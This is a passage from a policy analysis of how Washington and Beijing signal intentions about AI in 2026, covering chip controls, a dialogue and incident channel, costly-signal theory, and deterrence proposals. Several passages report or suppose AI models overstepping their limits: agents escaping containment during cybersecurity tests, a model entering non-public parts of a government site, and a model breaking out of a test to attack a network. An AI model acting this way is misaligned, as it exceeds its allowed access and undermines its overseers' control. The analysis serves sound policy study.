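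Around the same time, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected the idea. He had said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chinese state media described the slowdown proposal as a ploy to hold China back.

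That reading had some basis. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei had argued for strict limits on chip sales to China. He wrote that these limits could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, at least for a time, and that this lead might last. A Chinese official who remembered that essay could reasonably suspect a slowdown was another way to keep China behind. A slowdown would also have required less of a leading company than it seems, since its competitors would have had to slow down too.

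Trump's rejection of the proposal is evidence against a coordinated ploy, because a government using the proposal to trap China would have endorsed it. But the rejection also gave Beijing little reason to answer, since Amodei could offer to slow down one company at most and the president had refused to slow down the others.

It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders believed what their newspapers printed. Like the KGB officers who told Soviet scientists that Nixon's renunciation was a fraud, state media may have been telling readers what the government wanted them to think about a proposal it did not intend to accept.

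### Why chip controls change the meaning of a safety proposal

Chinese officials read an American safety proposal alongside American chip controls, and the controls can change what the proposal reveals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official sees a 30 percent chance that the United States is a security seeker. If Chinese companies could buy any chips they liked, a greedy United States would rarely propose a global slowdown, because China might use the time to catch up. Suppose a greedy United States would propose one 20 percent of the time, and a security seeker would do so 60 percent of the time. The proposal would then raise the official's estimate from 30 to 56 percent.

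Chip controls would make it harder for China to catch up during a slowdown, so a greedy United States would have less to fear from one. If a greedy United States would propose a slowdown 60 percent of the time, just as a security seeker would, the official learns nothing from the proposal and trust stays at 0.3. The official may also think that a greedy state is twice as likely as a security seeker to impose the controls. Trust then falls to 0.18, lower than if Washington had done nothing.

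Americans can give an innocent reason for the same combination. A security seeker that distrusts China would be afraid to slow down with China close behind, and it might want the controls to gain a lead that would let it be careful. This is another security dilemma, because Chinese leaders fear the very lead that would make Americans feel safe enough to slow down.

The export controls are also more credible signals than the assurances because they cause American companies to lose sales. Washington has made no comparable sacrifice to reassure China about AI.

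Even relaxing the controls has not reassured Beijing much. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision that summer. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security risks in the chip. A greedy United States could have sold the H20 for the reason Lutnick gave, so the sale was poor evidence of goodwill.

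In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. By November 2026 it was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering very few because China was trying to build its own. China would do this whether it feared being cut off again or was preparing for a long contest.

### The September agreement in two versions

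Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) briefly notes. Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. Afterwards the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version in a few sentences, and Berkowitz summarises the White House fact sheet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two:

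| | Chinese version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Channel | For "AI-related incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement still used "artificial intelligence". The wording itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy suggests that an American account of what Xi agreed to may go further than what the Chinese government will put in writing.

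On 10 November Bessent described a fuller agenda, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". China's public summary mentioned neither pre-release testing nor human judgment, according to EconoTimes.

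ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This could be a real sacrifice for Beijing, which has used silence as a punishment. China suspended several kinds of military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and its defence ministry declined a call from Lloyd Austin after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Once China has signed, refusing a call would break a written promise. The sacrifice would be modest, but Washington could easily see whether China answered.

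### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on the use of AI in war, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

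These versions differ greatly in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing its target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, while a rule about major operations would let machines make both decisions as long as a person had ordered the operation. Governments would also have to settle what "involved" means, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is barely involved in each decision.

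The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and make sure it always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi was talking about AI in general. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found that the foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

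A force that keeps the promise by waiting for human approval may lose to one that does not wait. But a greedy state could easily make the promise and then let its machines fire without approval. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because a missile launched by a computer looks the same on radar as one launched by an officer. The Pentagon has published a directive on autonomous weapons that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Congress can ask whether the armed forces follow it. Beijing publishes much less about its own rules. But the American directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, and a Chinese officer may doubt that Congress would hear about the most secret ones.

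In the same interview, Bessent undercut the agreement by saying that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction, because the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". But someone in Beijing could easily disagree, because if the United States stays far enough ahead, it may be able to keep a human in charge of every operation and still win, while China could not do the same.

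The chip restrictions may not have been meant as a message to Xi. They came during a scandal over allegations that a suspected Chinese spy had become close to Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned shortly before the summit. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. Any American administration would have felt pressure to look firm on chips that week, so the timing is weaker evidence of hostility than it seems, although the restrictions themselves remain.

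On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. A greedy state would dislike global rules because it would have to keep them, but a security seeker might also dislike them because it doubted that others would comply.

### The November round and the Miami meeting

There appears to be no public record that the dialogue's November round took place or that either government cancelled it. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but a few minutes of an hour-long summit would be a poor substitute for officials comparing how they test models. If officials met in private for the November round, it may have been useful to them, but it gave outsiders no evidence that the agreement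 was working.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The plans made public so far mostly concern trade. Reuters expected the leaders to address tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government seems to have announced an AI agreement for Miami or said who will run the incident channel.

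A consultant quoted by Ng suggested starting with farm trade, because an easy success could build trust for harder subjects such as AI. Yoder's objection to Kydd's trade treaty example applies here too. A China that wanted to dominate AI would still want soybeans, so its purchases are weak evidence of what its laboratories are doing.

### How Washington reads Chinese statements

Xi's statements on AI vary little. China's account of the September talks referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*), and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen used nearly the same phrase. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had also called for shared international rules.

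An American official who dismisses the phrase as scripted would be making a mistake if it also works as an instruction to Chinese officials. Officials in a one-party state take their lead from the leader's set phrases, and a ministry takes a risk if it ignores one that Xi has repeated often enough. But foreigners see only the phrase and can't tell whether any Chinese laboratory has delayed a model because of it.

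Secrecy makes good behaviour hard to recognise. American companies sometimes publish embarrassing accounts of what their own systems have done. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health insurance statistics. If Chinese companies publish fewer such accounts, they may have had fewer accidents or hidden more of them. Americans who already distrust Beijing will probably assume it is hiding accidents, much as Dulles attributed friendlier Soviet conduct to weakness.

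Personal warmth is easier to see, though just as easy to stage. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Even if Trump meant it, the assurance lasts only until his presidency ends in January 2029. Gorbachev's Western partners faced the same difficulty when they trusted him but not his possible successors. The friendship may help in a crisis before Trump leaves office, but neither government can learn much from it about who will control the other's most powerful AI in the 2030s.

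### Cheap talk, some cost, or the opposite message

| Act | Class | What a greedy state would give up by doing it | What the rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements to hold talks, 2023 and May 2026 | Cheap talk | A few days of officials' time | Whether the officials meet |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Cheap talk | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, 2026 | Mostly cheap talk | Little, if its lead is safe | Whether American companies slow down |
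| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Cheap talk | Nothing until a war | Very little |
| American licences for the H200 | Some cost | Part of its lead in computing power, in return for sales | Chips delivered |
| Memorandum on military crises | Some cost once signed | The freedom to refuse calls | Whether calls get an answer |
| Incident channel | Some cost once used | Secrecy about its own failures | The reports it sends, but not those it withholds |
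| Distillation by Chinese companies, as alleged by Washington | Undercuts Chinese assurances | Nothing; it gains | Partly, from how the models are used |
| Chip controls, 2023 to 2026 | Undercut American assurances | Sales, in return for a longer lead | The published rules |

A signal's class depends on the sender's situation as well as on the act. Chip licences would be a stronger signal if Washington sold its best chips instead of second-tier ones, and a weaker one if China no longer needed the chips. The memorandum and the incident channel are barely costly signals so far, because neither government has had to do anything unpleasant under them.

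### Reports that embarrass the sender

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because Washington and Moscow had a hotline throughout 1983 and it did nothing to correct the KGB's mistaken belief in November that American bases had gone on alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, make the case for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

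The channel could prevent some accidents even if neither side trusts the other. If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese network, a quick message could stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But a greedy government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the recipient would want details it could check against its own records. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond.

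A government would give better evidence of its intentions if it used the channel to report a failure that the other would never have discovered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the recipient's trust is 0.2 and that each year there is a 50 percent chance of a serious AI incident that the recipient can't see. If one happens, a security seeker reports it 50 percent of the time and a greedy state 5 percent of the time.

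| What the recipient gets | Chance from a security seeker | Chance from a greedy state | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a hidden incident | 25% | 2.5% | 0.71 |
| A report of an incident already in the newspapers | 95% | 90% | 0.21 |
| A complaint about the recipient's own models | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |
| No report of a hidden incident all year | 75% | 97.5% | 0.16 |

The second and third rows assume that a public incident, or an occasion to complain, has already arisen. The last row shows that a quiet channel can slightly reduce trust, because a recipient who believes that accidents are common will see a year without bad news as a sign of concealment rather than safety.

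This favours neither country consistently. American companies and journalists reveal many failures anyway, so an official report on one of those failures would add little. Washington would have to disclose something it could have kept secret, such as an accident inside a military programme. A candid Chinese report would be more surprising and could change more minds, but Beijing would give up more control over information than Washington usually has.

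The Chernobyl disaster is a partly encouraging precedent. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That August a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the accident. Its frankness impressed many of them, although it played down faults in the reactor's design. Within weeks, governments had agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. But fallout had made the accident impossible to hide, whereas an AI model that evades its controls inside a closed laboratory may leave no sign that other countries can detect.

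A greedy state could also report small failures to earn trust while hiding large ones, just as a greedy player in Kydd's game cooperates when the stake is low. A report is therefore more convincing when it contains something the rival could exploit, such as a weakness in the sender's safeguards, but this also makes it more dangerous for an honest sender. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggests in EconoTimes that the two sides might begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. They could do that safely, but they would learn little about each other's intentions because neither side would be taking a risk.

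Whether governments keep reporting serious AI incidents will depend largely on how the recipient treats the first report. If China admitted that one of its models had escaped control, some members of Congress would probably cite the admission as a reason for tighter chip controls. Chinese state media could present a similar admission from Washington as proof that American companies were reckless. Security seekers would learn from either response to keep quiet, and the recipient could then no longer tell their silence from a greedy government's.

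## Which AI signals a rival of the other regime type could believe

Most of what Washington and Beijing have told each other about AI is cheap talk, but both governments could send more convincing signals. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the first systematic list of such signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. The examples below are theirs, but the last column is an inference from Kydd's theory.

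| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | Would a greedy state do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public AI policies, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | Yes, if it expects no punishment for breaking its word |
| Sunk | Licensing rules, large testing facilities | Probably, because it also wants models that work |
| Installment | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres | Less readily, if outsiders see the results |
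| Reducible | Models that people can interpret more easily, work on standards | Probably, because it also wants to understand its models |

A rival would therefore learn little from most of these acts.

CSET studied signals about military AI, "democratic AI" and companies' release of language models. It used "democratic AI" to mean American commitments to build human rights and privacy into the technology. CSET warned that such commitments could alienate partners that don't share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. They could also frighten Beijing. A Chinese official who fears peaceful evolution might see a promise to spread democratic AI as a plan to undermine the Party, and would worry more if the promise seemed sincere.

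### What companies add to the message

In CSET's best-known company example, Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until a competitor had put out a similar product. CSET counted the delay as an installment cost. The sacrifice was real, but competition can wear down a company's restraint, and AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* records that Anthropic later changed its main safety commitment. In April 2026, Anthropic again held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model but gave only selected partners access because it was so good at hacking. Beijing could see that Anthropic was giving up sales, but could also suspect that Americans were keeping a powerful weapon for their own side.

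CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that matching messages from governments and companies can be a powerful signal. The American messages clashed in early 2026, when Anthropic refused demands from Pentagon head Pete Hegseth over military use of its models and he designated the company a supply-chain risk. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) judged that even a temporary designation would seriously harm Anthropic by disrupting its customer relationships.

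The refusal was good evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but it also showed Beijing that the American government would punish a company for insisting on limits. Anthropic's own message wasn't especially reassuring either. In rejecting Hegseth's demands, Amodei wrote of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*.

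CSET also warned that openness can conflict with security. To prove that a model lacks some dangerous ability, a government might have to let its rival examine the model closely enough to learn how to build one like it.

### Promising not to use an advantage that has yet to arrive

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a harder problem than CSET's. They ask whether the United States could convince China in advance that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten China's survival. If it couldn't, China might start a preventive war while it still had a chance.

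Invented numbers can illustrate their formal model. The United States is either a security seeker, which gains nothing by dominating China, or greedy. It sends a signal, and China then decides whether to attack. If China attacks, the preventive war gives each side a payoff of −10. If China holds back, the United States is certain to get its advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it gives a greedy United States 50 and China −100. If the United States doesn't use it, both get 0.

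| Size of the cost | The US pays whatever it does later (sunk or installment) | The US pays only if it uses its advantage (tied hands) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both types pay, and a greedy US then uses its advantage | Both types promise restraint, and a greedy US breaks the promise |
| 30 | Only a greedy US is willing to pay | Both types promise restraint, and a greedy US breaks the promise |
| 65 | Neither type is willing to pay | Both types promise restraint and keep the promise |

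In the middle column, a security seeker will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid war, while a greedy state will accept up to 60 because it also gains the chance to dominate. In Kydd's game, some stakes were too high for a greedy state but acceptable to a security seeker. Here the greedy state will always accept a higher cost than the security seeker, and Patell and Guest conclude that sunk and installment costs can never separate the two types in this setting.

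Tied hands work better once the penalty for breaking the promise reaches 50, the value of dominance. Reducible costs work at the same level, if the United States pays in advance and gets its money back by showing restraint. Both types make the promise, so China still doesn't learn which type it faces, but it is safe because even a greedy United States would lose by attacking. This is closer to the self-binding commitments that Maoz and Felsenthal described than to a signal of good intentions.

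The one exception would be a greedy government so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. It would refuse a sufficiently large penalty that a security seeker would accept, and its refusal would show that it was greedy.

The sunk-cost result depends on the assumption that the same sacrifice hurts both types equally. An act that took more than 60 from a greedy state and less than 10 from a security seeker would still separate them, but such an act is hard to find.

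### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest call the main obstacle the power shift problem. A cost that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant United States might not need their cooperation. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and won. Patell and Guest think breaking a promise would still do some damage to the country's reputation, but probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself.

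For the same reason, China can infer little from good American conduct now about how the United States would behave once nobody could resist it, much as Americans doubt China's restraint during its rise.

The type shift problem is that governments and their aims change. A president may sincerely renounce domination and lose the next election, or may find that the prospect of overwhelming power changes his mind. Patell and Guest's appendix works out how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. If p is the chance that a security seeker turns greedy before it gets its advantage, c is the cost of preventive war to the rival and V is what the rival would lose by being dominated, the rival holds back only if

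p ≤ c / V

With the numbers above, China holds back only if it puts the risk at 10 percent or less. A Chinese official who has watched American policy on Iran and Taiwan change with the presidency would probably put it higher. But if a preventive war might turn nuclear and leave China with a loss of 60, China would tolerate a risk of up to 60 percent. Fear of war may therefore do much to restrain China where reassurance can't.

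Patell and Guest also apply this limit to tied hands, which seems too strict. In their own model, a penalty that outweighed the value of dominance would also restrain a president who turned greedy later. The limit matters for signals that only reveal a government's present aims, and for penalties that the value of dominance might later exceed.

### Why China's uncertainty helps

The model assumes that China knows the advantage is coming, which makes the problem harder for Washington. Real Chinese leaders would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether Washington would use it against them.

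Suppose China's leaders think the first has a 50 percent chance of being true, the second 50 percent if the first is true, and the third 60 percent if both are. They would then put the chance of disaster at 15 percent, above the 10 percent limit. To reach the limit, Washington only has to reduce the last estimate from 60 to 40 percent. If they were sure about the first two, Washington would have to reduce it to 10 percent. If China expects to catch up, restraint also only has to last until it does.

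In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most important tasks, would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. His argument gives Chinese leaders grounds for a low first estimate. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if Fearon is right about what it can do.

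A breakthrough could also change beliefs quickly. If it raised China's first two estimates to 90 percent each, Washington would have to get the third down to about 12 percent, perhaps within weeks. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the long ambiguous period before AGI is the riskiest, because rivals may misjudge each other's progress and aims. Uncertainty reduces the amount of proof a calm government needs, but a frightened government may assume the worst, as Soviet intelligence did in 1983.

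### Measures that Washington could take soon

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since none would be enough alone. Diplomacy is the easiest, but even a greedy United States would lose nothing by giving assurances, and Beijing could not check them. Regular talks would still help Washington find out whether its other measures were convincing Beijing. They would also give Beijing new evidence every few months on whether American aims were changing.

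Washington could also have AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. Beijing could read the published text and test commercial models against it. But a greedy United States would lose little by doing this, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train away its refusals. Beijing could not test the models that the American military uses in secret, and it has reason to think they follow different rules. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that exceptions in Anthropic's policies let the Pentagon use Claude for deadly work that the company's usage policy would otherwise forbid.

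A sovereignty clause that nobody could remove would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it impossible for the United States to use its advantage. It would reassure even a China that was certain the United States was greedy. They see several obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably.
- Beijing would have to be confident that no secret model existed without the clause.
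- A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.
- Each model would have to refuse to help build a successor without the clause, and this stubbornness could stop developers from correcting a model that had learned bad goals.

Limits built into AI chips might enforce such a guarantee more firmly. If the chips prevented American models from acquiring dangerous abilities, a greedy United States would lose a great deal, but so would an honest one, because the same abilities are useful in ordinary research. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Beijing would also need a way to verify how Americans were using all their other chips.

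The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of caring about sovereignty. Beijing could see the appointments, but a greedy president could dismiss them once the United States had the advantage. The present leadership has sent a different message. Peter Quaranto notes that in January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". That phrase may have been meant for an American audience, but Chinese officials could read it too.

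Rules on how the government uses AI would create more friction. Washington could require an audit whenever anyone removed a model's safeguards, limit access to the unrestricted version and publish changes to the model's specification. It could also change the rules for Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. If a program has "waived" status, the defence secretary can leave some details out of reports to Congress and brief only a few senior members and staff. Patell and Guest suggest barring that status for weapons derived from AI. This would deprive a greedy government of some secrecy, but Beijing could read the rule without seeing the weapons, and might conclude that alarming ones were on the way.

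Congress could go further by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent serious retaliation. This would keep a greedy president from striking by surprise, though it would also slow an honest one somewhat. Beijing could read the law, and a new president could not repeal it alone.

The wording would matter a great deal. Presidents have argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 fell outside the limits on their war powers. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week, but AI weapons might finish a first strike in an hour without soldiers. The president can also restrict notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders and may be able to keep the other members uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest would tighten those exceptions too.

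Beijing might also doubt that Congress would vote against war, given its almost unanimous vote in 1995 to let Taiwan's president visit. Giving Congress more control over war might therefore reassure Beijing only slightly.

### Escrow, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures, which they think Washington is very unlikely to accept today. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. They suggest using AI chips, kept in a data centre in another country. Americans could still use the chips remotely, but the host government could destroy them if the United States broke its word. Beijing could see the buildings and perhaps count the chips.

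A greedy United States would lose computing power by attacking, but it might value dominance more than any number of chips that Congress would agree to send abroad. It might also seize the data centre when it attacked. Patell and Guest suggest using historical treasures instead, because AI would not make them more plentiful.

In 1986, Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can fire only after an attack on their owner. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself over a particular country. A greedy United States would give up its ability to strike first if active shields made up most of its arsenal. But Beijing would have to inspect some of America's most secret weapons and check that nobody had altered them. Washington might also try to fool the weapons' sensors to unlock them, and Beijing might try to fool the sensors to keep the weapons locked during its own attack.

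Automatic degradation would reverse the arrangement. If sensors detected an American first strike, the system would shut down important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm under that agreement meant lost trade, but one in an American command centre could leave the country defenceless, which would give an adversary a strong reason to cause one.

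Most of the measures Beijing could easily observe would do little to restrain a greedy United States. To verify the measures that would restrain it, Beijing would have to see inside weapons, chips and secret data centres. A war powers law is perhaps the best compromise, since outsiders can read it and presidents would find it inconvenient, though it may not cover the covert attacks that Beijing would fear most.

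### What Beijing could send Washington

Patell and Guest leave open how other countries could show restraint. The suggestions here are inferences from Kydd's theory and the Cold War cases, since nobody has tested them between these two governments.

How much China would give up by promising not to race for superintelligence depends on what it is trying to build. CNAS (2026) examines whether, and how far, Beijing is pursuing AGI. If China mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, it would give up almost nothing. Americans would learn something from the promise only if a China that was secretly racing would find it hard to keep.

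Candid reports of AI accidents would be a good start, and Americans can now compare Chinese reports with American ones. CNAS (2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. If Chinese companies run similar tests on similar agents, Americans will expect similar accidents. By reporting one, China would risk new chip controls, and it might get less sympathy than it would for a human error. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that security experts are less forgiving when a machine causes the accident.

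Beijing could let foreign evaluators into its laboratories. American researchers can already download and test many leading Chinese models, so evaluators would learn more from access to unreleased models and the people who train them. Even if China were honest, this access would expose trade secrets and perhaps how much its companies learn from American models. Access is a better signal than most because China would take a further risk if it were hiding a military project, which the evaluators might discover. But they would see only the laboratories that admitted them. Soviet visitors to Fort Detrick in 1991 saw an empty weapons centre and remained suspicious.

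Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this kind of access is hard to arrange for AI because civilian and military systems are often identical, so an inspector who could rule out military use would also learn military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, with special hardware or watermarks, and shuts out firms that don't comply. Inspectors could then check the military systems and leave the rest alone. But a greedy state could use an unmarked civilian model for military purposes, which might be hard to detect.

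China could also restrict its own laboratories, for instance by forbidding them to let AI systems design their successors without human supervision. It already requires companies to register and assess chatbots before offering them to the public, but those rules serve partly to control political speech and don't cover models that stay inside a laboratory. A wider rule would suit an honest China, which also has reason to fear losing control of its AI. Like Gorbachev's domestic reforms, it might be worth adopting however Washington responded. If a greedy China obeyed such a rule, it would give up its best chance of a sudden lead.

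Americans would doubt that Beijing would enforce its own limits on AI, because no Chinese court or newspaper could stop the Party from secretly exempting a military laboratory. Publicly fining a favoured company or holding back a flagship model would be better evidence, although a delay caused by a chip shortage would look much the same as a model held back on purpose.

A negotiator with real authority would make other promises more believable. A Chinese foreign ministry diplomat can't commit the armed forces or the laboratories, but someone Xi Jinping had visibly put in charge of both might be able to. Appointing such a person is not a costly signal by itself, since a greedy China could do it too. The evidence would come later, if laboratories and military units made the changes the negotiator had agreed to. Chinese leaders may also worry that Washington has nobody of equal authority to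 send, because no American official can promise what Congress or the next president will do.

### The signals compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the arguments above, and nobody has measured them.

| Signal | Cost to an honest sender | Cost to a dishonest sender | What the rival could see | Would it survive a new leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Washington** | | | | |
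| Diplomatic assurances | None | None | The words | No |
| Sovereignty clauses for models | Small | Small, as it can retrain them | The text and public models | Only if nobody edits them |
| Limits built into chips | High | Very high, if they hold | Little without inspection | Yes, while the chips are in use |
| Cautious appointees | Small | Small, as it can dismiss them | The appointments | No |
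| Rules on military AI and secret programmes | Some secrecy | Some secrecy and speed | The rules, not the programmes | Only if Congress makes them law |
| War powers law | Some speed | Surprise | The law, not covert action | Yes, unless Congress repeals it |
| Chips in escrow abroad | Some control over them | The chips, if it attacks | The data centre | Yes, while they stay abroad |
| Active shields | Weaker defence if they fail | Its first strike | Little without inspection | Yes, unless it builds other weapons |
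| Automatic degradation | Disaster after a false alarm | Key assets, if it attacks | Little without inspection | Yes, unless it builds around the trigger |
| **From Beijing** | | | | |
| Reports of hidden accidents | Embarrassment, perhaps new chip controls | The same, plus clues to secret work | The reports, not the omissions | Only as a habit |
| Access for foreign evaluators | Trade secrets | The same, plus a hidden project | The laboratories that admit them | Only while access continues |
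| Binding rules on laboratories | Some speed | Its chance of a sudden lead | The text and any punishments | Only if the Party keeps them |
| Negotiator with authority | Little | Little | Whether orders follow | No |

### If no state can trust a rival with superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think that assurances of peaceful use will fail when they matter most. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If only one state had AI scientists far better than any human, it might invent weapons that defeated nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not stake their survival on its good intentions.

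Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on threats. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think sabotage is feasible because data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and most AI companies have weak security. States would explain in advance what would provoke them, above all a project in which AI systems designed their successors without human involvement. Responses would start small and get harsher. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push governments towards inspections and eventually an enforceable treaty.

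This approach is attractive for a democracy and an autocracy that can't read each other's intentions, because it would work whether the rival is greedy or seeks only security. It would also still apply after a change of president.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threats are credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike. He also thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. In February 2026 he wrote that most accounts of Chinese official thinking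 found no fear of an approaching strategic defeat.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered some of this. They argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold, as American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack seem to. They also cite projections that self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

Their case is weaker on what rivals could see. Deterrence lets a state ignore its rival's motives, but the state still needs to know what the rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that each side could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and sabotage it. The KGB's officers made a similar mistake when they counted lit windows and parked cars.

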